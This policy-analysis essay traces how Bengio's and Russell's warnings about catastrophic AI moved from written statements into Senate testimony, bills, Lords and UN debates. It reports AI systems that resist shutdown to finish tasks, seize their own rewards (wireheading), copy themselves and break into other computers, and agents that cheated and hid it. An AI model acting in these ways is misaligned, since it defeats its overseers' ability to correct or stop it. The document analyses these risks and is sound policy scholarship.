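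If the probability is tiny, an advocate can still try to justify action by counting a larger loss. Ng's one in ten million was for human extinction, which is worse than ten lost years. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each, close to the figure American agencies use, gives a loss of $80,000 trillion. Halving Ng's risk would then be worth $4 billion, enough to justify a research programme but not a law costing a trillion dollars. An advocate who also counts everyone who might ever live can make the loss so large that any probability justifies any cost. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed thief who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. There is a tiny chance that he is telling the truth, so if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that there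 is something wrong with the calculation. Bengio and Russell did not argue this way, since both thought the danger was substantial.

A probability can be unknown without being tiny, so doubt about which expert to believe is a bad reason to treat the risk as zero. A senator might think there is a 90% chance that Ng is right and a 10% chance that someone who puts the risk at 10% is right. The combined estimate is then about 1%, well above the threshold.

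Caution does not always favour regulation, because laws can create dangers too. Bengio worried that restricting access to AI would concentrate power in a few companies. He also told senators that a democracy in sole control of superhuman AI might one day cease to be one. Measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse largely avoid this problem. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, for instance, would give legislators more information about the risk and do little harm if the risk proved small.

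### What regulation costs

Senators heard much less about the downsides of acting. Russell said there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", because an AI system that harms people is not good AI. But makers of harmless systems would also have to pay for tests and wait for licences.

Russell's only evidence about the burden of licensing came from restaurants. He wrote that they need about ten kinds of permit and must train every employee, yet about 50,000 new ones open in the United States each year. This shows that licensing can coexist with a busy industry, but not how many restaurants it kept from opening. The comparison with AI is also limited because restaurant inspectors know what to look for.

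Russell listed nuclear power among the technologies that governments had regulated reasonably successfully, but it is a less comforting example. American utilities started building almost no reactors between the late 1970s and 2013. Strict rules were one of several causes, as was slower growth in demand for electricity. Air pollution from some of the coal plants that ran instead killed people.

Delay could be very expensive if Russell was right about the benefits. He valued AGI at $14 quadrillion on the basis of about $900 trillion a year in extra output, so postponing it by a year would cost about $900 trillion. Assuming a catastrophe would destroy that future income as well as 8 billion lives, a law that halved the risk would justify a year's delay only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 2%. That is roughly ten times the threshold for the trillion-dollar law, so the case for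 a proposal depends heavily on whether it would slow AI down or only make companies keep records.

Bengio wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. Russell estimated that AGI start-ups were receiving $10 billion a month, so Bengio's proposal would have cost at least $120 billion a year. Russell thought no government agency could match the companies' resources. He proposed to make the companies pay, by forcing them to withdraw any system that broke certain rules until they could show it would never do so again. He reasoned that a company facing bankruptcy would have a strong incentive to understand its own product.

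### Bengio's four factors

Bengio linked his remedies to four conditions that must hold for an AI to do major harm. He called them "choke points" because a government could act on each.

| Factor | Part of the argument it addresses | Examples of his remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Access: who can use or alter the system | Mass harm, especially through misuse | Licences for people and companies; limits on who can obtain advanced models |
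| Misalignment | Unintended goals | Independent audits; a ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
| Raw intellectual power | AI exceeding human ability | A register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Scope of actions | Mass harm | Limits on internet access and tools; closer monitoring of biotechnology companies |

He compared controlling access to the way authorities select airline pilots for skill and trustworthiness. He also wanted several secure, nonprofit laboratories in different countries to develop defences against rogue AI in case all four kinds of control failed. Having more than one would let the work continue if a partner government turned hostile.

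Regulation could reduce the risk a hundredfold by acting on all four factors. If a catastrophe required all four conditions, and rules made each of them 68% less likely, the overall chance would fall to about a hundredth. This is only an illustration, since Bengio did not explain the hundredfold figure and the conditions are not so separate. A terrorist with a powerful model doesn't need it to be misaligned. OpenAI would be among the first companies to get a license, and its agents suggest that a licensed company can still build a dangerous system.

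One of Bengio's proposals would have restricted developers far more than a register would. He suggested strict requirements or a ban on highly advanced systems built with methods known to risk producing goals of their own, "such as reinforcement learning", until there was clear evidence that the systems were safe. Cohen had recommended something similar to the House of Commons, and Bengio thanked Cohen for feedback on the statement. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. A ban in 2023 might have held back much of the progress that followed, as well as the behaviour that now worries investigators.

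### Russell's rule and the missing test

Russell's main principle was that a company must show its system is safe before selling it. Partly joking, he said food safety experts had assured him that far more regulations applied to sandwiches than to AI systems. The number of rules is a poor measure of protection, but the comparison makes it harder to argue that regulating AI at all would be extraordinary.

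Russell admitted, however, that while a food inspector can take a sandwich's temperature or test it for bacteria, no such test existed for AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. Nor could anyone identify the earlier systems that might lead to them, or give companies an approved design to follow, as regulators can with nuclear plants. He wrote that if existing safety methods were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

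If regulators applied Russell's principle strictly without a clear test, they would have to approve everything or nothing. To avoid this, he proposed a short list of forbidden behaviours that anyone could recognise, including copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists make biological weapons and defaming real people. A system that did any of these would have to be taken off the market. He said that passing this test would be necessary but would not prove a system safe.

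Russell included defamation on a list meant to help prevent extinction because he thought a company that can't stop its model from falsely accusing people of crimes doesn't control the model well enough to rule out worse behavior. The inference is reasonable, but a company could block defamation with a crude filter and learn nothing about how the model works.

He also wanted every provider to build in a kill switch and use it if the system copied itself or broke into other computers. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers three years later, so the trigger was well chosen. But his rule about withdrawing products would not have covered agents still in testing, and neither would Ng's rules for uses.

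To deal with criminals who ignore the rules, Russell proposed changing the computers. Most computers run any program they do not recognise as malicious. He wanted chips that would run only programs that came with a mathematical proof of safety. Checking such a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so governments could enforce the requirement there. But a proof requires a precise definition of "safe", and Russell said nobody had one for the most dangerous systems.

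### What Blumenthal and Hawley adopted

On 8 September 2023, six weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The framework text from Blumenthal's office resembles the witnesses' recommendations, but most of its ideas were circulating before they testified.

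| Proposal in the framework | At the July hearing | Before the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Licences from an independent oversight body | Bengio and Russell supported licensing | Altman had proposed it to the same subcommittee in May |
| A right to sue AI companies | The witnesses nodded when Blumenthal asked | The two senators had already introduced a bill |
| Reports of serious incidents | Blumenthal suggested it and the witnesses agreed | Aviation already had such a system |
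| Export controls | Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the supply of chips and models | The government had restricted chip exports to China since 2022 |
| Watermarks on deepfakes | Amodei and Russell discussed labelling and watermarks | Companies had promised watermarks to the White House |

CSET notes that its executive director had also raised licensing with a House committee in June. Blumenthal listed licensing, outside testing and transparency in his opening remarks, before any witness spoke. He had already read the witnesses' written statements, which may have influenced him, but he cannot have got the list from the hearing itself. The hearing probably had more effect on his sense of urgency. He repeated Russell's story about Rutherford and called the warning about AI "a siren blaring".

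The framework omits the parts of the testimony most specific to loss of control. It doesn't mention extinction or superhuman AI, provide for forced recalls, or fund safety research or defences against rogue systems. At the hearing, Blumenthal used "safety brakes" to mean a way to shut an AI system down. In the framework, the term covers telling people when AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. Those measures would help someone whose loan application was rejected by a computer, but they wouldn't stop an AI system from copying itself.

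Three years later, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At the September 2026 hearing, Blumenthal urged support for a bill by the pair that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Roll Call reported that the dangers the bill covers include loss of control, so this part of Bengio's case was in a bill by then. But many other people had used the phrase since he testified, and nothing links the bill to his testimony in particular.

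### The House of Lords and the next decade

British legislators considered similar warnings and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the report's main message was that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more to promote opportunities and deal with near-term risks.

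Unlike Bengio and Russell, the committee estimated the likelihood of existential risks, calling it "almost certain" that they would not materialise within three years and "highly likely not within the next decade", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. The committee still favoured mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

The committee thought it "highly likely" that there would be no existential disaster within ten years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a chance of about 80% to 90%. If the committee meant the same, it left a 10% to 20% chance of disaster, though it may have meant a much smaller one. In a November 2024 debate, recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, one peer took the committee's phrase "non-zero likelihood" to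 mean a remote chance, and said its three-year assurance was "not very reassuring" for anyone hoping to live longer than that. Another speaker agreed that the danger was not imminent but said it still needed a regulatory response.

The committee's verbal estimates are too vague for an expected-loss calculation, and its conclusion shows how easily people can dismiss a risk as unlikely before considering the size of the loss. According to CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, an earlier Lords report had criticised the government's own planning for the same "bias against low likelihood-high impact risks".

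The peer who was unimpressed by the three-year assurance had been influenced by a conversation with a scientist rather than by testimony. He described talking with Hinton in the House some months earlier.

### The bills of autumn 2026

In September 2026, more American legislators called for new AI rules. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) linked their calls to public warnings from two researchers, though the break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed Congress. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Neither researcher was testifying to a legislature.

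Hawley announced his liability bill on 29 September, the day before his subcommittee heard from Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo, so their spoken testimony cannot have inspired it, though METR's investigation of the break-in, published in August, may have. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, wanted both criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable for reckless use.

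Paul Ohm, the law professor at the hearing, explained that existing law might not be enough because some hacking offences require proof of intent and were written with human criminals in mind. He recommended strict liability, which makes developers pay for damage even if they were careful. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley favoured the standards that apply to other products. A week later Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

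Liability has an advantage for a legislator who cannot estimate the risk, because the company has to estimate it instead. Russell supported the idea in 2023, saying that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, a warning label would not excuse the company. But the threat of a lawsuit works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it is worth and nobody could sue after an extinction. For example, a company worth $500 billion with a 1% chance of causing $1,000 trillion in damage imposes an expected loss of $10 trillion on the world, but its own expected loss is only $5 billion.

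Lawmakers had proposed transparency rules before the break-in. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, published in early June, Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) describe a 269-page draft of the act, released by members of both parties, that would require leading developers to report to the government and submit to outside audits. It would also override some state laws. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft with a new liability framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. When Blackburn questioned Russell in July 2023, she asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods, so her draft is weak evidence that the warnings about catastrophe persuaded her.

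The kill switch bills come closest to something Russell had asked for. He wanted companies to be required to switch a system off when it did certain things, but the House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, so officials would first have to learn that something was wrong. Kokotajlo went much further and asked the government to move computing power away from automated AI research, which the liability bills would not do. In November the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged Congress to create a special committee of both chambers to deal with the danger from such research.

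Republican leaders' main objection was competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead, according to AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026). At the September hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst also stressed the need to compete. President Trump preferred voluntary commitments that company executives had signed the day before, which he called "morally binding".

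In an expected-loss calculation, the objection increases a law's expected harm and reduces its expected benefit. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the risk may hardly fall, and it could rise if the new leader is less careful. The witnesses of 2023 had partial answers. Amodei said that export controls would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. Bengio wanted an agreement with China on safety measures. Russell, who had just visited China, thought Americans slightly overstated the threat from Chinese AI. The objection is stronger against proposals that would slow American companies more. It is a serious problem for a long pause, but much less of one for a requirement to report break-ins to the government, which would take companies very little time.

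## What survives from written statement to spoken answer

Russell (2023) warned of risks "up to and including human extinction" in the summary at the front of *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, his statement to the July 2023 hearing. Neither he, Bengio nor Amodei said "extinction" aloud at the hearing. The only person who did was Blumenthal, the chair, who had read the statements beforehand. The witnesses also gave most of their reasons for expecting a catastrophe only in writing.

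### What the scientists cut

Bengio's oral statement was about 610 words and Russell's about 680. Bengio spent well over half of his on the four factors that governments could influence and on what governments should do. Russell spent about a third of his on rules. Blumenthal had just said he wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws", so focusing on policy was a sensible use of five minutes, but it left little time to explain why AI might be dangerous.

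| Premise | Bengio, written | Bengio, oral | Russell, written | Russell, oral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may soon exceed people | A few years to a couple of decades; advantages of computers over brains | "a few years or decades" | Missing breakthroughs; Rutherford and Szilard; investment | AGI "on the horizon"; rapid progress; the $14 quadrillion prize |
| It may pursue unintended goals | Contracts; resisting shutdown in order to finish a task | Half a sentence on "misaligned" strategies | King Midas; recommenders; imitation; Sydney | King Midas, recommenders and imitation, in four sentences |
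| It could do mass harm | Three scenarios; the AI with a bank account | Malicious users; harm through people or the internet | Poisons and viruses; acting without a body | Weapons, mentioned only in proposed rules |
| People might not notice or stop it | Loopholes close only after someone exploits them | Current methods "not demonstrably safe" | Opacity; hidden weaknesses; deception | Opacity; Turing's warning |
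| Governments should act before proof | COVID; the plane that experts disagree about | Five years may be too short to prepare | Makers must show that products are safe | Safety and innovation do not conflict |

Bengio's oral statement left out the comparison with contracts, the part of his written statement that he aimed most directly at legislators. It also left out the argument that an AI system might resist being switched off in order to finish its task. A senator who had not read the written statement heard that an AI system might develop "misaligned" strategies, but not how that could happen.

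Russell kept more of his reasoning but stated it more confidently. He wrote that language models "may absorb all-too-human goals" but said aloud that they "probably" do. He put the value of AGI at "about" 14 quadrillion dollars in writing and "at least" that much in speech. He had written at one point that theory and simulations "suggest" recommenders manipulate people, but he told the senators that recommenders had learned to do it. He also shortened a 1951 quotation from Turing, cutting "seems probable" from the prediction that machines would soon outstrip people and "at some stage" from the statement that people should expect them to take control.

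All four changes made the danger sound more certain, and senators had no easy way to notice this while listening. Each change matters little on its own, and people usually hedge less when they speak. But Russell also left out the main evidence on the other side, his own view that AGI still needed several breakthroughs.

His conclusion, however, became milder. He left out extinction and compared Turing's warning to an email from an alien civilisation announcing its arrival, and humanity's response to an out-of-office reply. The joke was effective, since Blumenthal picked it up minutes later, but it conveys that people ignored a warning without giving any reason to believe the warning.

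Bengio's oral statement was milder than his written one throughout. He had written of a "significant probability" that superhuman AI was only a few years away, but told the senators that human-level AI "could be" within a few years or decades. When speaking, he also renamed one of his four factors from "misalignment", the problem, to "alignment", the solution.

### Four words

The table counts four words and phrases, including plurals, in the July 2023 hearing and in two of Bengio's later texts.

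| Speaker and stage | "Extinction" | "Loss of control" | "Rogue" | "Misalignment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, written statement | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Bengio, oral statement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bengio, answers | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Russell, written statement | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Russell, oral statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Russell, answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amodei, oral statement and answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
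| Blumenthal, opening and questions | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bengio, Senate forum, December 2023 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Bengio, UN Security Council, September 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn used none of them.

These counts are a crude measure, because a speaker can describe a catastrophe without these words. Russell's written statement also refers three times to "existential risk", and Bengio's says that AI could "significantly disempower humanity". Still, Bengio did not use the word "extinction" in any of the five texts, although he had signed the May 2023 statement about it. TRT World's headline on the hearing mentioned human extinction, but the word came from Blumenthal or from Russell's written statement.

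"Misalignment" disappeared once people began to speak. "Rogue" survived, but its meaning changed. In Bengio's prepared statements, it always described AI. In the questions and answers, five of its eight uses referred to human groups, such as "rogue nations" or a "rogue organization" that might steal a model. Bengio used it twice about AI. Russell used it once and blurred the two meanings, following "rogue AI" immediately with "the bad actors". A listener could easily have concluded that "rogue AI" meant people misusing AI rather than losing control of it.

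### What the senators asked

Blumenthal began with the 2024 election, saying that nothing focuses Congress's attention like an election. In his first round, Hawley asked who owned Anthropic and what Google might do with its technology. In his second, he asked about computer chips, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. Klobuchar asked about fake political videos, telephone scams and researchers' access to data, and Blackburn asked about privacy and Nashville's musicians. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, attended, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's record contains no question from him.

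Blumenthal was the only senator to ask about superhuman AI, and only after all four senators who spoke had taken a turn. His exchanges with the witnesses about superhuman AI, countermeasures and ways to switch systems off take up roughly a sixth of the questions and answers. Including the discussions of biological weapons tests, incident reports and openly released models would raise the share to perhaps a third.

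Those exchanges were almost entirely about remedies. Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were achievable and whether companies should have to build in "safety brakes". Nobody asked why an AI system would act against its operators, and no witness explained it in an answer, so the second premise, on which Bengio and Russell had each written several pages, went untested. Metcalfe and Bell had asked Cohen harder questions in the House of Commons six months earlier.

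A subject could come up without anyone examining it, as safety brakes did. Blumenthal credited Russell with the idea that companies should be able to terminate an AI system, and gave the example of a model "spreading like a virus". Amodei, the only witness who replied, agreed but talked about testing products before release and recalling those that later turned out to be unsafe. A company can recall a product it still controls, but Bengio's written statement was about a system that tries to prevent this, and a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers might also be out of the company's reach. Blumenthal then moved on to AutoGPT.

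### What the chair brought back

Some of the missing material still came up at the hearing because Blumenthal had read it, though he changed parts of it. In his opening remarks, he described an AI device "programmed to resist any turning off". Bengio had written that someone could deliberately give an AI this aim, but that the aim could also arise by itself as a means to some other goal. Blumenthal mentioned only the first possibility, which is easier to prevent because a law could forbid companies to do it.

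Blumenthal also read out Lord Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, which Russell had not had time for. Russell had told the story to show that a dangerous technology can arrive sooner than experts expect. Blumenthal went on to the Manhattan Project and the moon landings, and concluded that "we know how to do big things" and could therefore regulate AI. The story supports Russell's point much better than Blumenthal's, because a physicist's sudden insight shows that research is unpredictable but doesn't show that Congress can pass a difficult law.

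These additions show that a written statement can shape a hearing even when the witness does not repeat it. But they depended on one senator who had prepared carefully and was already worried. Hawley also referred to a written statement, choosing Amodei's recommendation on chips because it led to his own concern about China.

### From elections to nuclear bombs

The scientists answered the senators' questions and sometimes used them to bring up a larger danger. When Blumenthal asked about elections, Bengio agreed that labels on AI content would help, then pointed out that people can download a released model and cheaply retrain it as a political troll. He first said he did not know how to fix this but, when invited to suggest something, said governments could stop companies from releasing more large models. Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked about openly released models in general.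 Bengio gave nearly the same remedy, but now he talked about weapons instead of trolls. He quoted Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if such bombs were software.

Bengio also gave the senators a different reason for tying social media accounts to identified people. His written statement presented the rule as a defence against AI systems, but at the hearing he offered it as a way to protect voters and compared it to banking rules. This was a fair description, since the rule could do both. A senator could support it without accepting any of Bengio's beliefs about superhuman AI, so agreement at the hearing is weak evidence that his argument persuaded anyone.

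Amodei did something similar when Hawley asked about Taiwan. He said that new chip factories in the United States would take five to seven years, while the most frightening uses of AI might be two or three years away and truly autonomous AI "maybe not much longer". This connected a familiar worry about supply chains to the long-term risk he had named but not discussed in his opening statement.

Other questions took the witnesses outside their expertise. Russell told Blackburn that he was "not really an expert on copyright at all" and recommended a colleague. When he compared labels on fake videos to the clear terms that credit card companies must print, Klobuchar objected that a credit card is not like a false report of a nuclear explosion. He then suggested a big red frame around every machine-generated image. His expertise in AI control added little authority to these answers, which took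 time he might have spent discussing control.

Near the end, Hawley asked all three witnesses what Congress should do right away. Russell wanted systems that behave unacceptably to be removed, and he wanted an agency because, he said, AI would eventually produce most of the country's economic output. Bengio wanted as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Neither mentioned loss of control. When Blumenthal invited closing remarks, Bengio explained why a single agency would work better than ten.

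### The Senate forum of December 2023

Five months later, Bengio wrote for senators again, this time for the closed forum of 6 December. The forum's title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", so catastrophic risk didn't have to compete with elections for attention. His statement was about half as long as his July statement but used "loss of control" more than twice as often. Russell also contributed, and said in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that his remarks drew partly on his July testimony.

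Bengio restored the argument about self-preservation but replaced the contract analogy with three ways an AI system could acquire a harmful goal. Someone could deliberately give it one, and he noted that some AI researchers had said publicly that they would like AI to replace humanity. Developers could also fail to give it the goal they intended, since nobody knew how to do this reliably. Or a system trained with rewards could come to value the reward itself, and take control from its operators so that it could reward itself.

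This last route is close to Cohen's argument, and Bengio thanked Cohen for feedback. Bengio told the senators that theory shows "it happens if an AI trained with rewards is capable enough". This is a stronger claim than Cohen made to the House of Commons, where he said only that it "could" happen, and Bengio omitted all the other assumptions that Cohen's paper needs. Like Russell in July, Bengio made a step of the argument sound more certain by shortening it, though he did so in writing, where he could easily have added a few words.

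The forum statement also described a slower loss of control, which the July statement did not. If AI systems become cheaper and faster than people, organisations may let them make more decisions to keep up with competitors. Checking those decisions costs money, so people check fewer of them. This could happen without any AI resisting shutdown or deceiving anyone, which makes it easier for a sceptic to accept. The slower pace also leaves people more time to notice and change course.

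Bengio's description of the odds changed too. In July he used the phrase "low probability, high impact". In December he wrote that all the academic work he knew of suggested that a catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". That work may not represent scientific opinion as a whole, because researchers who consider the danger far-fetched have little reason to write papers about it. In the same paragraph, Bengio acknowledged a limit to how confident anyone could be about dangers that researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory.

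Bengio now mainly recommended that developers have to prove a dangerous system safe before fully training it, not just before selling it, as Russell had proposed in July. He also asked for an off switch that a regulator could trigger, because a company might be unwilling to turn off a system that was making money. The House kill switch bill of 2026 takes a similar approach.

### Parliament in Ottawa

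In his July statement, Bengio recommended Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to the senators as an example of a flexible law, because it set out broad principles and left the details to regulations, which a government can change faster. On 5 February 2024 he testified about the act to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. He appeared by video with a specialist in AI law, another Montreal professor and the director of Canada's national AI research strategy, according to the committee's *Evidence* (2024). The committee was studying Bill C-27, which contained the act, so its members had a specific text to amend. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

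Bengio began one of his answers with "Maybe the shortest-term concern", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He had organised his oral statement in Washington similarly, starting with "immediate" risks such as discrimination, then "growing" ones such as disinformation, then loss of control. This order lets a committee begin with harms it already recognises. It may also suggest that loss of control can wait, which is the opposite of what he believes.

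When Bengio returned to the industry committee in 2026, Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois asked him a question that assumed the danger was real. Ste-Marie said that Bengio was working full time to make people aware of the risks, and asked how Parliament could get the public to take them more seriously. He suggested advertising campaigns or a committee devoted to AI, according to openparliament.ca. Bengio replied that general education needed to improve. A question like this gives a witness influence but, like Blumenthal's questions, doesn't test the argument.

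### The Security Council in September 2026

Bengio opened his speech to the UN Security Council by telling members that in recent months AI agents had escaped containment, cheated on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He gave no date for human-level AI and did not mention superhuman AI. In July 2023, by contrast, he had presented his revised timeline before describing any of the severe risks.

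In 2023, no such attack had happened, so he had to ask senators to imagine an AI that could break into other computers. Citing real incidents made his case less dependent on predictions and easier to check. He said that "many independent experts" had validated the behaviour, which overstates the outside scrutiny of the attack on Hugging Face, since METR's investigation had three investigators and six days at OpenAI. The incidents also support only part of his conclusion. To connect the cheating agents to "humanity's fate", he offered little more than the observation that companies were racing to make their systems more powerful.

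Bengio had also briefed the Council in September 2025, so the audience was much the same. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, speakers at that debate warned that the "misuse or weaponization" of AI could threaten humanity's existence. A year later, Bengio began with what AI systems had done themselves and listed misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as separate threats.

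Differences in audience better explain other changes. In 2023 he had urged the United States to lead, and told Blumenthal that research on countermeasures could begin with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, or the G7 group of wealthy democracies. He wanted to share some of the research only with trusted partners. He did not repeat these proposals at the Security Council, where China and Russia have permanent seats. He said instead that "no company and no country" should build a system capable of large-scale harm, and that the race threatened every nation.

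He also made a personal appeal, which he had not done in his July 2023 testimony. He compared the world's situation to a car speeding into fog with his children and grandson beside him, then spoke of a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago who wanted the same things for their children. He did not mention discrimination in the speech, though it was the first risk he had named to the senators.

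## How testimony differs from the scientists' own papers and books

Before they testified to the Senate in July 2023, Bengio and Russell had each argued in writing that AI could be catastrophic. Bengio had published two long blog posts that May and June. Russell had written a popular book, *Human Compatible* (2019), and had just finished a paper on the ways AI could harm a whole society. They gave senators the same broad argument, but cut some parts to a line or left them out, including each scientist's own idea for making AI safe.

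### Bengio's hypotheses and claims

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023) laid out the argument almost like a proof, beginning with two hypotheses. The first was that brains are biological machines, so other machines can in principle be as intelligent as people. The second was that a computer that could learn as well as a person would overtake people, because computers can pool what they learn and read far more. Bengio added that evolution was limited to about 12 watts for a human brain, while a cluster of 10,000 processors for training language models uses about a million watts.

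The argument is that someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals by itself, and that such an AI would be "potentially rogue" unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity. The conclusion is that someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as scientists know the principles of superintelligence.

Bengio's argument depends mostly on his definition of a potentially rogue AI, which is an autonomous system that *could* do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. A system can therefore meet the definition and never hurt anyone. Bengio raised this objection himself and replied that nobody yet knew how to align such a system well enough, and that a slight misalignment could become dangerous once an AI was much more powerful than people.

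Bengio gave the senators the second hypothesis, supported by Hinton's comparison of computers with brains, but left out the first hypothesis and the objection. He told them when he and other experts expected human-level AI instead of arguing that brains are machines. This was sensible, since the argument about brains shows only that such AI is possible, and legislators need some idea of when to expect it. But he also left out the plain admission that harm might not follow.

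The post explains how an AI trained with rewards might seize control of those rewards. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and neglects to eat. Bengio compared it to a company lobbying for laws that raise its profits without benefiting society. In July he told legislators about companies that follow the letter of the law while violating its spirit, but he didn't mention lobbying.

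He also told readers that banning autonomous AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 "would be a good start". In his Senate statement, he mainly proposes licences, registration and audits, and one item in a long list suggests strict requirements or bans for some kinds of system.

### An equation and 22 objections

A month before the hearing, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that society did not change its rules:

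- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A happens, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A happens, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The chance of a catastrophe is then roughly:

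P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

If B and C are independent, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them happens. A reader who chose 50% for A, 30% for B, 50% for C and 80% for D would get 6.5%. Raising D to 99% would reduce this to about 0.3%, so the result depends heavily on how well the defences would work.

Bengio did not put his own numbers into the equation, and he left it out of his testimony. Ng, a sceptic, recommended much the same method to senators that December and worked through it for them, arriving at one in ten million.

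The FAQ adds that cutting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This holds only if it was already unlikely that anyone would misuse them. Suppose a million people have access, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a catastrophic instruction. Somebody will then almost certainly give one. With 1,000 people, the chance falls to about 1%, a hundredfold reduction. Bengio may have had a calculation like this in mind when he told Blumenthal that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely.

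His forecast was also more precise in the FAQ, where he gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. If the other 5% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he saw about a 2.5% chance that it would arrive within five years. A month later, he wrote to the senators that there was a "significant probability" that it was "just a few years away". Few readers would take that phrase to mean 2.5%, although even a 2.5% chance of a disaster is significant in one sense.

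Most of Bengio's FAQ consists of 22 objections and his answers. One objection is that people could unplug a dangerous AI. Bengio answers that it might gain power too quickly or too quietly for anyone to react, might have copied itself, or might provide services that some people would fight to keep. Another is that extinction is so uncertain that people should ignore it. He replies that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely", and that people should investigate a plausible danger even when its details are unclear. In his written testimony, he told senators that he had considered arguments for less concern, and gave them a link to the FAQ. He later went through the objections again in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

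### What Bengio told readers after the hearing

Bengio revised his testimony for the *Harvard Data Science Review* as *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). His essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy* two months after the hearing, differs more from what he told the senators. It expands his recommendation for a network of secure laboratories that would build AI to defend people against rogue AI. He wanted the laboratories to keep their methods secret, partly because a rogue AI could read anything they published. He conceded that nobody knew how to guarantee that the defensive AI would itself be safe.

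In the essay, Bengio also wrote that LeCun had publicly disagreed with the statements Bengio had signed about AI's dangers. In his earlier written testimony, Bengio cited LeCun in support of his own timeline without mentioning this disagreement.

He also took a more extreme position on small risks in his writing. He had told the senators only that he leaned towards prudence, but he wrote that even "the tiniest probability" of a major catastrophe was unacceptable. Taken literally, this stricter standard raises the problem of Pascal's mugging again, because no law could reduce the probability to zero.

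### Russell's assistance games

Russell described the King Midas problem to the senators, but mentioned his own solution only in a list of research topics, with a note. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. Such a machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

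Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in 2016. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both do well to the extent that the outcome satisfies the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are.

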